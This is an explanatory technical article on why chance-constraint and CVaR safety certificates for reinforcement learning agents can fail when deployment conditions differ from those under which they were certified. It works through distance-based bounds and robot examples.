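# Why chance-constraint and CVaR safety guarantees fail when deployment differs from certification

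## What a chance constraint and a CVaR bound promise

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers apply it to walking robots, drones, energy storage and financial trading, where some outcomes are too bad for reward elsewhere to make up for. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds explicit limits on harm. Two of these limits concern rare events. A chance constraint caps how often the agent may cross a safety threshold, and a constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the average harm in its worst cases.

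A developer who wants to rely on such a limit needs a certificate, which is a proved or statistically supported statement that the risk is below the limit. The evidence usually comes from a simulator, a test track or past data. Deployment conditions may differ from all of these, so a certificate that was correct for the test conditions can be false once the agent is deployed.

### Policies, trajectories and costs

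A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A trajectory is one complete run of states, actions and costs. The cost of a trajectory, C, is a number that measures the harm done during the run, and higher values are worse. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car driving to a charging station. The car uses energy at every step, and the total must stay below what the battery holds.

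The standard mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost for each step, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In the usual version of the problem, the developer looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit ℓ.

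Three things determine the probability of every possible trajectory, and so of every possible total cost: the distribution of starting states, the policy's possibly random choice of actions, and the transition probabilities that govern where each action leads. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) takes the averages in its analysis over this distribution of trajectories. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) likewise specifies the transitions, policy and starting distribution for each violation probability.

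The reference distribution, P, is the trajectory distribution for which a developer obtained a certificate. The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of trajectories that the agent meets in use. If any factor that determines the trajectory distribution changes, Q will generally differ from P, even if the policy's code stays the same.

### From average cost to rare harm

Limits on expected cost are popular partly because expected cost has the same structure as expected reward, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). But they are a weak guard against individual bad runs. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that acts twice per run and incurs a cost of 1 each time it moves, with a cost limit of 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, which is within the limit,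 but it moves twice and exceeds the limit in 81 percent of runs.

A chance constraint addresses the frequency directly:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

Here ε is the share of trajectories that may exceed the limit. In robotics a violation is often a yes-or-no event, such as a collision at any moment of the run. Because ε applies to a whole trajectory, the risk it allows over a given period depends on the trajectory's length. Mestres and colleagues train on ten-second episodes. An hour of operation contains 360 such episodes, so if ε = 0.001 per episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one violation in the hour can reach about 30 percent.

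A low enough limit on the average cost does imply a chance constraint. When costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(C > ℓ) ≤ E[C]/ℓ, so keeping the expected cost at or below εℓ keeps the probability of exceeding ℓ at or below ε. But this condition excludes many acceptable policies. Lu and Yi simulated a battery on a small power grid in which up to 15 percent of trajectories could exceed an overload limit. Their chance-constrained method found the best policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 samples per state and action. The method that used Markov's inequality returned no policy with 10,000 or fewer samples, and even with perfect knowledge of the grid, its best policy earned slightly less (4.455 against 4.464).

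Value at risk (VaR) expresses the chance constraint as a cost instead of a frequency. VaR at level ε is the smallest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most ε. Requiring VaR to be at most ℓ is therefore equivalent to the chance constraint, as Tangri and Calliess note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

Neither form measures how bad the violations are. A limit on the number of crashes counts a scratched bumper the same as a pedestrian's death. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, consider this a very serious defect of VaR and recommend CVaR instead. CVaR at tail fraction β is the average loss over the worst fraction β of outcomes; banks call it expected shortfall. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists applications of CVaR to medical side effects, stock shortages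 and robot collisions, as well as investment portfolios.

Suppose that the cost limit is 10 and that ε and β are both 0.05. Two policies have these costs:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in 90% of trajectories | 2 | 0 |
| Cost in 6% of trajectories | 8 | 8 |
| Cost in 4% of trajectories | 12 | 57 |
| Expected cost | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| P(C > 10) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| VaR at 0.05 | 8 | 8 |
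| CVaR at 0.05 | 11.2 | 47.2 |

Both policies meet the chance constraint, and an engineer who looked only at the mean, the violation rate and the VaR could not tell them apart. The worst 5 percent of policy B's trajectories are the 4 percent that cost 57 and one percentage point of the 6 percent that cost 8, so its CVaR is (4 × 57 + 1 × 8)/5 = 47.2. Rockafellar and Uryasev's general definition splits groups of equal-cost trajectories in this way when needed, so that the tail always has size β. The common shortcut of averaging all costs at or above the VaR is correct for continuous costs, but here it would include the whole 6 percent and give policy B only 27.6.

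An earlier paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, supplied the formula on which most later work relies:

CVaR_β(C) = the minimum over z of z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/β

(In that paper β is the confidence level, so 0.95 there corresponds to a tail fraction of 0.05 here.) Raising z slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(C > z)/β times that amount. The sum therefore falls while P(C > z) is greater than β, and it stops falling at the VaR. For policy B, z = 0 gives 55.2, z = 57 gives 57, and z = 8 gives the minimum, 47.2. The minimization doesn't require knowing the VaR in advance, and an average over sampled trajectories can replace the expectation.

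With ε = β, a CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint at the same ℓ. If the worst 5 percent of outcomes have an average cost of at most 10, the lowest cost among them is at most 10, so no more than 5 percent of all outcomes exceed 10. A policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still violate the CVaR limit, as policy A does with a CVaR of 11.2. CVaR also changes less abruptly with the tail fraction. When the fraction drops from 0.041 to 0.039, policy B's VaR jumps from 8 to 57, while its CVaR rises from 55.8 to 57.

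### How developers obtain a certificate

One approach is to build the constraint into training. The algorithm runs the current policy, estimates reward and risk from the sampled trajectories, and changes the policy to raise reward while it keeps the estimated risk within the limit. Rare violations make this hard, because most batches of trajectories contain few of them or none, and researchers have tried several substitutes for the raw violation count:

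- Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost from the mean and variance alone. The bound is safe but can be very loose. For policies A and B above it gives violation probabilities of about 10 and 71 percent, where the true figure is 4 percent for both.
- *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the simulated trajectories by a safety measure and requires the relevant quantile of the sample to lie within the limit.
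- Mestres and colleagues found that the yes-or-no constraint tended to stall learning. They use a smoothed cost for each step instead, chosen so that a limit on its sum implies the chance constraint (up to a small correction for discounting).

Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation this way, and the policies worked on the real machines without further training. They also prove that, with high probability, violations stay within a stated bound throughout training. The proof requires a minimum number of sampled trajectories per update and sufficiently small steps, and its bound grows with the bias of the estimates. They say that their experiments did not meet these two conditions and that they have no tight figures for the bias. Tangri and Calliess also bound violations during training, but their bounds leave out the error from estimating costs on a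 finite sample. Training against a constraint therefore tends to produce a promising candidate, which then has to be certified by a separate check.

The simplest check is to count failures. The developer freezes the policy, runs it on n fresh, independent trajectories from P, and records how many violate the limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 0.001, the developer needs 0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, or 2,995 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. Even a policy with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the allowed rate, would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only about 22 percent of the time.

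One of Lu and Yi's algorithms includes a check of this kind. After training, it draws fresh trajectories and accepts the policy only if the observed violation rate plus a margin of ρ/2 is within the limit; otherwise it returns "unresolved". The check needs 2 ln(2m/δ)/ρ² fresh trajectories per constraint, where m is the number of constraints and δ is the permitted probability of a wrong acceptance. This works well for limits of several percent. For a single constraint with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it needs about 1.84 million trajectories, because the formula covers any failure rate and doesn't make use of the expected count being close to zero.

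To bound CVaR, the developer needs a ceiling K on the cost of any trajectory as well as a count of failures, because one unseen catastrophe could otherwise dominate the average. Given that ceiling, setting z = ℓ in the formula above shows that a policy that meets the chance constraint has a CVaR of at most ℓ + ε(K − ℓ)/β.

Split conformal prediction, the remaining method, uses held-out data to set an error margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, explain it with a car that must avoid a pedestrian. A predictor, trained beforehand, forecasts the pedestrian's path. For each of N held-out recordings, the developer computes a score: the largest distance at any moment between the forecast and the path the pedestrian really took. The developer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the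 k-th, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number.

That score becomes the radius of a tube around the forecast path, and the car plans a route that is safe wherever the pedestrian is in the tube. With 99 recordings and ε = 0.05, the radius is the 95th smallest score. If k exceeds N, the radius is infinite, so a finite radius at ε = 0.001 requires at least 999 recordings.

The method needs no model of how pedestrians move, but it does need the recorded scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks, so it falls among the lowest k with probability k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but scores recorded in summer may well not be exchangeable with the score for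 a pedestrian crossing an icy road in January.

### The failures allowed and the chance of a misleading test

A statement such as "95 percent confidence in a failure rate of at most 0.001" contains two probabilities, which readers often confuse. The failure rate, ε = 0.001, is the share of future trajectories that may fail. The confidence error, δ = 0.05, is the probability that misleading certification data produced a certificate that is false even under P. The required number of failure-free trials is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, so a tenfold cut in ε raises it from 2,995 to about 30,000, while a tenfold cut in δ raises it only to about 5,300. Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Lu and Yi write δ for the permitted violation probability and ζ for the confidence error, while Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write α and δ for the same two quantities.

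The basic conformal rule has no separate δ because its guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as the new case. Some sets of recordings produce a tube that is too narrow and others produce one that is wider than necessary, so only the average failure rate is guaranteed to be at most ε. With 999 independent recordings and ε = 0.001, the rule uses the largest score. The resulting tube then has a 0.999^999, or about 37 percent, chance of a true failure rate above 0.001. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the developer would need to use the largest of 2,995 scores, by the same arithmetic as in the failure count.

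Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also give a version that keeps the two probabilities separate. It subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) from ε before choosing the quantile. With 1,000 recordings and ε and δ both set to 0.05, the radius is the 989th smallest score, instead of the 951st under the basic rule.

δ is a property of the test procedure, not the probability that a policy which passed is unsafe. If a developer tests twenty candidates on 2,995 separate trials each, and their true failure rates are all just above 0.001, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Lu and Yi's second algorithm avoids this problem by certifying the model of the environment instead of the individual policy. It estimates the transition probabilities once, puts a confidence set around each estimate, and computes a worst-case violation probability within those sets. With high probability, the result is valid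 for every policy in the class simultaneously.

Neither ε nor δ accounts for a change of distribution. ε limits the probability of failure on trajectories drawn from P, and δ limits the probability of drawing a misleading sample from P. More trials under P can reduce both but provide no information about Q. Suppose a delivery robot fails whenever it starts on ice and at no other time. If one test run in 2,000 starts on ice, its failure rate is 0.0005, so a certificate for ε = 0.001 is correct. In a week when a fifth of its runs start on ice, its failure rate is 0.2.

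Changes of this kind have four main sources. The dynamics and states may differ from those of the simulator, as when a real floor has less friction or a sensor records a scene that no test contained. Other agents may respond to the policy, as when pedestrians who cross calmly in front of a slow car behave differently when it accelerates. The environment may also drift on its own, as markets and weather do. Finally, a developer, or a learning process that keeps running after release, may update the policy, and P depends on the policy. The new policy can then lead the agent into situations that the old one never reached, so the old test results contain no trajectories from them.

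## How much a certified bound says about another distribution

A certificate obtained under P does not limit the risk under Q unless someone adds an assumption about how the two distributions differ. The argument has three premises:

1. The certificate limits a risk under P.
2. In deployment, the agent's trajectories come from Q.
3. Data from P do not limit Q.

A developer who has only the certificate and the data behind it therefore has no bound on the risk in deployment.

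Next winter's weather doesn't affect the tests of the delivery robot that fails only on ice, so the chance of a clean test record is the same whether one run in 2,000, one in five or every run next winter starts on ice. A clean record is therefore no evidence for one of these winters over another, even though the robot would fail on every run in the harshest.

Test runs can't confirm that Q equals P, even for a warehouse robot that will work in the building where it passed its tests. The two distributions may well be equal, but that depends on conditions in the warehouse after testing.

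The claim that data from P do not limit Q is easier to dispute. Suppose a larger test shows that the robot fails on every icy start and on no dry one. The developer then knows the failure rate for any share of icy starts, because it equals that share. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, develops this idea for controllers that choose plans from forecasts. The certificate there covers a declared family of changes in how often each context occurs, provided that the outcome probabilities within each context stay the same. In a synthetic test with 100,000 fresh episodes, two corrected forecasters kept the bias in the estimated value of the chosen plans below 0.04 for every declared shift in initial velocity. The uncorrected forecaster had no certified shift at that tolerance. (The certificate concerns the estimated value of plans, not the risk of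 a violation.)

The proviso is itself an assumption about Q. If the robot's wheels wear down and it starts to slip on wet floors too, reweighting the old runs will not reveal it. In *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025) study car parks that use parked electric cars as a shared battery. They consider provable guarantees extremely hard to give without some connection between the two distributions.

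That connection usually takes the form of an ambiguity set, a set of distributions for which the bound must hold. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) describes the two extremes. If the set contains only the true distribution, the problem is the ordinary one with known probabilities. If it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, only the worst outcome matters and the probabilities drop out. Most ambiguity sets lie in between and contain all distributions within some distance of P, called the radius. What a certificate guarantees under Q then depends on how the developer measures that distance.

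### Bounds on the failure rate

The total variation distance, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. A violation is an event, so

Q(C > ℓ) ≤ P(C > ℓ) + d ≤ ε + d.

With ε = 0.001 and d = 0.01, the failure rate under Q can reach 0.011, eleven times the certified limit. It reaches this bound if 1 percent of all trajectories change from harmless under P to violations under Q. A distance of 0.01 is small by most standards. Someone guessing from a single trajectory whether it came from P or Q would be right at most 50.5 percent of the time. Further testing under P can bring ε close to zero, but it doesn't reduce d, so the bound under Q will still be at least 0.01.

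A limit on the likelihood ratio gives a bound that does shrink. If no outcome is more than M times as probable under Q as under P, the same is true of every event, and so

Q(C > ℓ) ≤ M × P(C > ℓ) ≤ Mε.

With M = 2, a certified failure rate of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.002, and a rate of 0.0001 to at most 0.0002. When the robot's share of icy starts rises from one in 2,000 to one in five, M is 400 and d is 0.1995. The robot's true failure rate under P is 0.0005, so both bounds give exactly 0.2. This is the worst case for either bound, because all of the added probability goes to trajectories that fail.

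Some ordinary changes in the distribution make both the total variation bound and the likelihood ratio bound too loose to be useful. Suppose the cost is normally distributed and exceeds the limit in 0.1 percent of runs, which puts the limit 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the limit is only 2.09 standard deviations away, and about 1.8 percent of runs exceed it. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.38, so the first bound guarantees only that the failure rate is at most about 38 percent. The likelihood ratio keeps growing as the cost increases, so it has no maximum and the second bound places no limit on the failure rate.

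The same shift increases the violation rate by a larger factor when the certificate is stricter. It raises a rate of 5 percent to 26 percent, a factor of about 5, but it raises a rate of one in a million by a factor of about 87.

Small changes also accumulate over a trajectory. A developer may be able to say how far each step's transition probabilities could be from the simulator's, but the bounds above need a distance between whole trajectories. Suppose that each step differs by at most η in total variation. One can then pair up runs from the two environments so that a pair that has agreed so far continues to agree at the next step with probability at least 1 − η. After T steps, a pair still agrees with probability at least (1 − η)^T, so

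d ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^T.

With η = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is 0.63. To keep d at 0.01 over those steps, each step's error must be below about 0.00001. Likelihood ratios multiply, so if each step's ratio can reach 1.01, the ratio for 1,000 steps can reach 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. These are worst cases, and many simulator errors don't affect safety. But to justify a smaller figure, a developer has to show that the errors are harmless or cancel out.

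### CVaR as a worst-case average

CVaR appears to offer a way around the problem, because it already contains a worst case over distributions. Let w be the factor by which Q multiplies the probability of each outcome, and suppose that w is never above 1/β. The factors can't be negative, and they must average 1 under P so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With E for an average under P, the mean cost under Q is E[wC]. For any threshold z,

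E[wC] = z + E[w(C − z)] ≤ z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/β.

The equality holds because w averages 1. The inequality holds because replacing the negative values of C − z with zero can only raise the average, and because w is at most 1/β. The right-hand side is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimize over z to get CVaR, so the mean cost under Q can't exceed CVaR. It equals CVaR when Q multiplies the probability of the worst β share of outcomes by 1/β and drops all the others. This gives the dual form of CVaR:

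CVaR_β(C) = the largest mean cost over all Q with a likelihood ratio of at most 1/β.

At β = 0.05, the permitted factor is 20. For policy B in the earlier table, the worst Q raises the share of trajectories that cost 57 from 4 to 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent cost 8, and trajectories that cost nothing have probability zero. The mean cost under Q is 0.8 × 57 + 0.2 × 8 = 47.2, which equals the CVaR computed earlier.

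Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use this equivalence to argue that minimizing CVaR also provides robustness to model errors. A certificate with CVaR at most 10 guarantees, without further testing, that the mean cost is at most 10 under every Q within a factor of 20 of P.

This guarantee limits only the mean cost under Q, and CVaR was meant to give stronger protection than that. To limit CVaR itself under Q, the developer can use the fact that, for a likelihood ratio of at most M, CVaR at β under Q is at most CVaR at β/M under P. With M = 2, the developer must average over the worst 2.5 percent of trajectories under P instead of the worst 5 percent. This raises policy A's CVaR under P from 11.2 to 12, and policy B's from 47.2 to 57.

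A more serious restriction is that the factor of 20 applies to the whole trajectory. Chow and colleagues show that CVaR equals the highest mean cost an adversary can cause by multiplying the transition probabilities at each step, provided the product of the factors along any trajectory is at most 1/β (here 20). The adversary may use the whole factor at one step or spread it over several, but can't apply it in full at every step. Spread evenly over 10 steps, a factor of 20 allows an increase of 35 percent per step. Over 1,000 steps, it allows only about 0.3 percent per step (20^(1/1,000) = 1.003).

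Lasting changes in the environment are often far larger than that. Suppose a drone meets a gust with probability 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, then moves to a site where the probability is 0.02. A typical run at the new site has 20 gusts, which makes it about 50 times as probable there as at the old site, so the change is outside the budget even though gusts are still rare. A measure that allows for the worst outcome at every step would cover the change, but Chow and colleagues describe such measures as very conservative.

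Reweighting also cannot make an impossible event possible. Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the factors affect only events with probability above zero, since twenty times zero is still zero. If no simulated floor is icy, ice has no influence on CVaR at any β. The likelihood-ratio bound has the same gap, because M is infinite if Q allows something that P excludes. The gap widens when the developer uses a finite sample of recorded runs in place of P, since every outcome missing from the sample then has probability zero. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) raise this objection to a family of ambiguity sets built from likelihood ratios in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, and consider it most serious when there are many uncertain quantities and few data.

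### A correction to the CVaR algorithm

Chow and colleagues also proposed a dynamic programming algorithm for finding the policy with the best CVaR, which treats the adversary's unspent budget as part of the state. Many later papers built on it. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the algorithm can return the wrong policy and the wrong value, no matter how finely it divides the budget.

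The counterexample has a single decision and uses rewards, so higher is better. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and β is 0.5. In one state it always receives 10. In the other it can take a safe action that gives 0, or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. With the safe action, the worst half of the outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20 percent of outcomes that are −50 and another 30 percent that are 10, which average −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

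The error comes from the order of the choices. Under CVaR, the agent fixes its policy before the adversary picks the worst reweighting. The algorithm in effect lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the adversary divided the budget between the two states. The agent won't have that information in reality, so the computed value is too favourable, and a certificate based on it would be false even under P.

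The error does not affect the dual form or the equivalence with an adversary's budget. Hau and colleagues give a new proof that the step-by-step calculation is correct for a policy fixed in advance, and note that methods that track the cost so far, instead of the remaining budget, do not have the problem. Godbout and Durand later traced the error to cases in which no single assignment of the budget is consistent with all the step-by-step calculations. They also constructed an example in which no single budget-tracking policy is best for every starting β, and recommended training a separate policy for each risk level. A simpler safeguard for certification is to freeze the policy the algorithm returns and estimate its CVaR from fresh trajectories.

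### Bounds on CVaR and small shifts in cost

CVaR under Q also has bounds that do not rely on likelihood ratios. Suppose that every cost lies between 0 and B, and let z be the threshold that minimizes the CVaR formula under P. The quantity max(C − z, 0) then lies between 0 and B − z. When the distribution changes by d in total variation, the mean of such a quantity can rise by at most d times the width of its range. The formula divides that mean by β, and using the same z under Q can only overstate the CVaR there. The increase in CVaR is therefore at most (B − z)d/β, and so at most

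Bd/β.

With B = 100, d = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the limit on the increase in CVaR is 20. If Q raises the cost of 1 percent of policy A's trajectories, taken from the lowest-cost ones, to 100, the worst 5 percent consist of that 1 percent and the 4 percent that cost 12. Their average is 29.6, up from 11.2, an increase of (100 − 8) × 0.01/0.05 = 18.4. Without a ceiling on cost, the increase would have no limit, because the 1 percent could cost any amount. The ε + d bound for a chance constraint needs no ceiling because the probability of a violation doesn't depend on how bad the violation is.

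Total variation counts every change of outcome equally, whether a cost rises from 8 to 8.1 or from 8 to 80. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the size of the change. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. If Q raises every cost by 0.1, the Wasserstein distance between the two cost distributions is 0.1, but the total variation distance can be as high as 1.

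For a Wasserstein distance of ρ between the cost distributions, CVaR rises by at most

ρ/β.

This holds because max(C − z, 0) never changes by more than C does, so its mean rises by at most ρ. The formula divides that mean by β, so CVaR rises by at most ρ/β, even if costs have no upper limit. With ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the increase is at most 2. It is exactly 2 when the cost of every trajectory in the worst 5 percent is 2 higher under Q and all other costs stay the same.

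A chance constraint has no comparable bound. If every trajectory has a cost of 9.99 and the limit is 10, the violation rate is zero. Adding 0.02 to each cost raises the rate to 100 percent, although ρ is only 0.02. The increase depends on how many trajectories have costs just below the limit, which neither ε nor ρ measures.

Chen and colleagues describe the worst case exactly for a finite set of recorded outcomes. An adversary with a limited budget for moving outcomes pushes them into the unsafe region, starting with the closest, until the budget runs out. The chance constraint still holds if moving a share ε of the outcomes into the unsafe region would take at least the whole budget. For policy A, 4 percent of trajectories already violate the limit of 10, and the next closest have a cost of 8. Pushing another 1 percent of trajectories to the limit takes a budget of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so a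 shift of 0.02 in average cost uses up the margin between 4 and 5 percent. A shift of 0.1 can bring the violation rate to 9 percent.

A Wasserstein guarantee for a chance constraint therefore also requires a safety margin. *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Shen and Jiang, 2021) uses a result that expresses this margin as a CVaR condition. Among the share ε of outcomes closest to the unsafe region, the average distance from it must be at least the Wasserstein radius divided by ε. A small ε therefore requires a very wide margin. With a radius of 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the average distance must be at least 10 units. Pantazis and colleagues give a bound that is easier to compute. If outcomes move by μ on average, at most a share μ/R of them can move by more than R. If the developer counts every outcome within R of the unsafe region as a violation and certifies a violation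 rate of ε, the actual rate under Q is at most ε + μ/R.

A Wasserstein ambiguity set allows probability mass to move, so it covers outcomes that have probability zero under P, provided they are close to possible ones. This is an advantage over reweighting, but it depends on how distance is measured. The bound ρ/β uses distances between costs, whereas an engineer is more likely to know how far friction or an obstacle's position could shift. To convert a shift in friction into a distance between costs, the engineer needs a limit on how much the cost can change per unit of friction. Near the point where wheels begin to slip, no useful limit exists, because a tiny change in friction may turn a normal delivery into a crash.

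### Perturbed risk levels

A developer can also use all these bounds in reverse, to find how strict the certificate under P must be to keep the failure rate at or below ε for every distribution in an ambiguity set. The required limit is the perturbed risk level, the largest number such that every event with at most that probability under P has a probability of at most ε under all distributions in the set. For total variation it is ε − d, or zero if d is larger than ε. For the likelihood ratio it is ε/M. The developer runs the usual test under P with this level in place of ε, and the confidence error δ keeps its meaning.

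*On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) compared five distances using the same 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, the paper searched for the normal distribution P that needed the smallest radius to cover all 25, then calculated the perturbed risk level for a target of 0.01. The last column below adds the number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate this level with 95 percent confidence. With no allowance for a change of distribution, that number is 299.

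| Distance | Standard deviation of P | Radius | Risk level required under P | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 2.03 | 2.05 | 0.0049 | 610 |
| Chi-squared | 1.75 | 0.36 | 0.0003 | 9,985 |
| Total variation | 1.59 | 0.24 | 0 | – |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1.59 | 0.19 | 0 | – |
| Hellinger | 1.48 | 0.23 | 0 | – |

Every row uses the same 25 distributions, so the results differ only because of how the difference from P is measured. Total variation, Kullback–Leibler, Hellinger and chi-squared distances all summarize differences over the whole distribution, so a rare event can become many times more likely while using little of the radius. Within a total variation radius of 0.24, for instance, an event that is impossible under P can have a probability of 24 percent, so no test under P could guarantee a limit of 1 percent. (On the usual definition, the zero for Kullback–Leibler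 is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ before rounding, which would take well over 100 billion failure-free trials to demonstrate.) A limit on the likelihood ratio applies to each outcome separately, so the limit certified under P has to be 2.05 times smaller than the target, however small the target is. In this example, the likelihood ratio gave the best result for every target below 0.4.

The advantage has a condition attached. Between two normal distributions, the largest likelihood ratio is finite only if P has the wider tails. For a single variable, Heinlein and colleagues derive the formula

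M = (s/σ) × exp((m − μ)²/(2(s² − σ²))),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of P, and μ and σ are those of Q. This is why their search chose a standard deviation of 2.03 for P, which is wider than any of the 25 distributions it had to cover.

It also suggests a remedy for the earlier example, in which a shift of one standard deviation gave an infinite ratio. If the developer certifies the policy under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the formula gives M = 2.24 for the same shift. The policy must then pass a harsher test, because extreme conditions are more common under the wider distribution and the permitted failure rate is less than half the original. Training and testing across many varied simulators widens P in a similar way.

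Heinlein and colleagues checked their bound on a simulated controller that plans two steps ahead under random disturbances. They designed its plans for disturbances spread evenly over a square, but the test disturbances fell only in the square's four corners, where they were four times as dense as assumed. With 1,000 sampled disturbances per plan, the bound on the expected violation rate was about 0.2 percent for the assumed distribution and 0.8 percent for the test distribution. They repeated the procedure 800 times, with 40,000 test trajectories each time, and the measured rates were slightly below the bound. The experiment confirms that the bound can be accurate as well as safe when M is known, as it was here because the experimenters had picked both distributions.

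### Where the radius comes from

In practice, the developer doesn't know d, M or ρ, and can't estimate them from data drawn from P, for the same reason that the developer can't use those data to estimate the failure rate under Q.

Statistical methods for choosing a radius often address only sampling error. An estimate of P gets closer to P with more data, and a developer can choose a radius around the estimate large enough to include P with high probability. Chen and colleagues mention this use, and Heinlein and colleagues suggest that their 25 distributions could come from repeatedly resampling one dataset. A radius chosen this way shrinks as the dataset grows, and it doesn't protect against a change after the data were collected. A developer who uses it for that purpose will have the smallest allowance for change when the dataset is largest.

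The radius can also be based on past variation. Pantazis and colleagues let the car park's operator set it from historical differences between days and from validation data. This is reasonable if the future differs from the past about as much as past days differed from each other. Their numerical test can't show whether a real car park would stay within the radius, because they scaled each of the 40 altered distributions they generated to lie within it. The test does show that the protection has a practical effect. The average violation rate of the robust policy stayed below the certified level, as the theorem predicts, while that of a policy trained without the added protection exceeded the level certified for the robust policy with 2,000 samples.

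Some developers may prefer to specify a mean and covariance instead of a distance. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, consider all reward distributions with a given mean and covariance. The reward guaranteed with probability 1 − ε is then √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations below the mean. At ε = 0.001 this is 31.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.09 for a normal distribution. This margin covers uncertainty about rewards but not about transition probabilities, which they assume are known exactly. They also analyse sets that allow some error in the mean and covariance, but someone must again choose the size of that error.

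A developer who has data from Q could use them to set the radius, but may not need one. Estimating the probability of one event to within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 18,400 trials by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality). Total variation is much harder to estimate for long trajectories because it is the largest difference between the probabilities under P and Q over all events. Showing directly that the failure rate under Q is at most 0.001, at the same confidence, takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If the developer can run trials under deployment conditions, counting failures there is usually better than measuring the distance from P and applying a bound.

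When such trials are too dangerous or the conditions do not yet exist, the developer can still calculate how much the distribution can change before the rate exceeds a tolerable level. If the certified rate is 0.001 and a rate of 0.01 is tolerable in use, the rate stays within 0.01 when the total variation distance is at most 0.009 or the likelihood ratio is at most 10. If the cost is normally distributed, its mean can rise by 0.76 standard deviations. For the delivery robot, a ratio of 10 corresponds to ice at one start in 200, provided nothing else changes. The developer can compare that figure with local weather records before the first winter.

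## Changed dynamics and unfamiliar states

When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state has different consequences. A real floor may have less friction than the simulated one, a motor may respond later, or a patient's body may react more strongly to insulin. By contrast, if next winter brings more ice, the robot meets icy floors more often, but each floor still behaves as it did in the tests.

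### From a small error to an unfamiliar state

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and must stop before a shelf. In a simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.50, it needs 41 centimetres to stop, so training may produce a policy that brakes 43 centimetres from the shelf. If the real coefficient is 0.45, the robot needs 45 centimetres and hits the shelf at about 0.45 metres per second. A delay of 0.02 seconds in the brakes has a similar effect, because in that time the robot covers another 4 centimetres.

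The simulated robot stopped two centimetres from the shelf, but the real one is still moving at 0.6 metres per second when it reaches that point. Training never included that combination of position and speed, so the developer has no evidence about how the policy will act there or estimate the danger. Many safe-learning algorithms estimate danger with a cost critic, a neural network that predicts future cost from the current state and action. The network fits data from states that the policy visited in the simulator, so its output for other states is an extrapolation.

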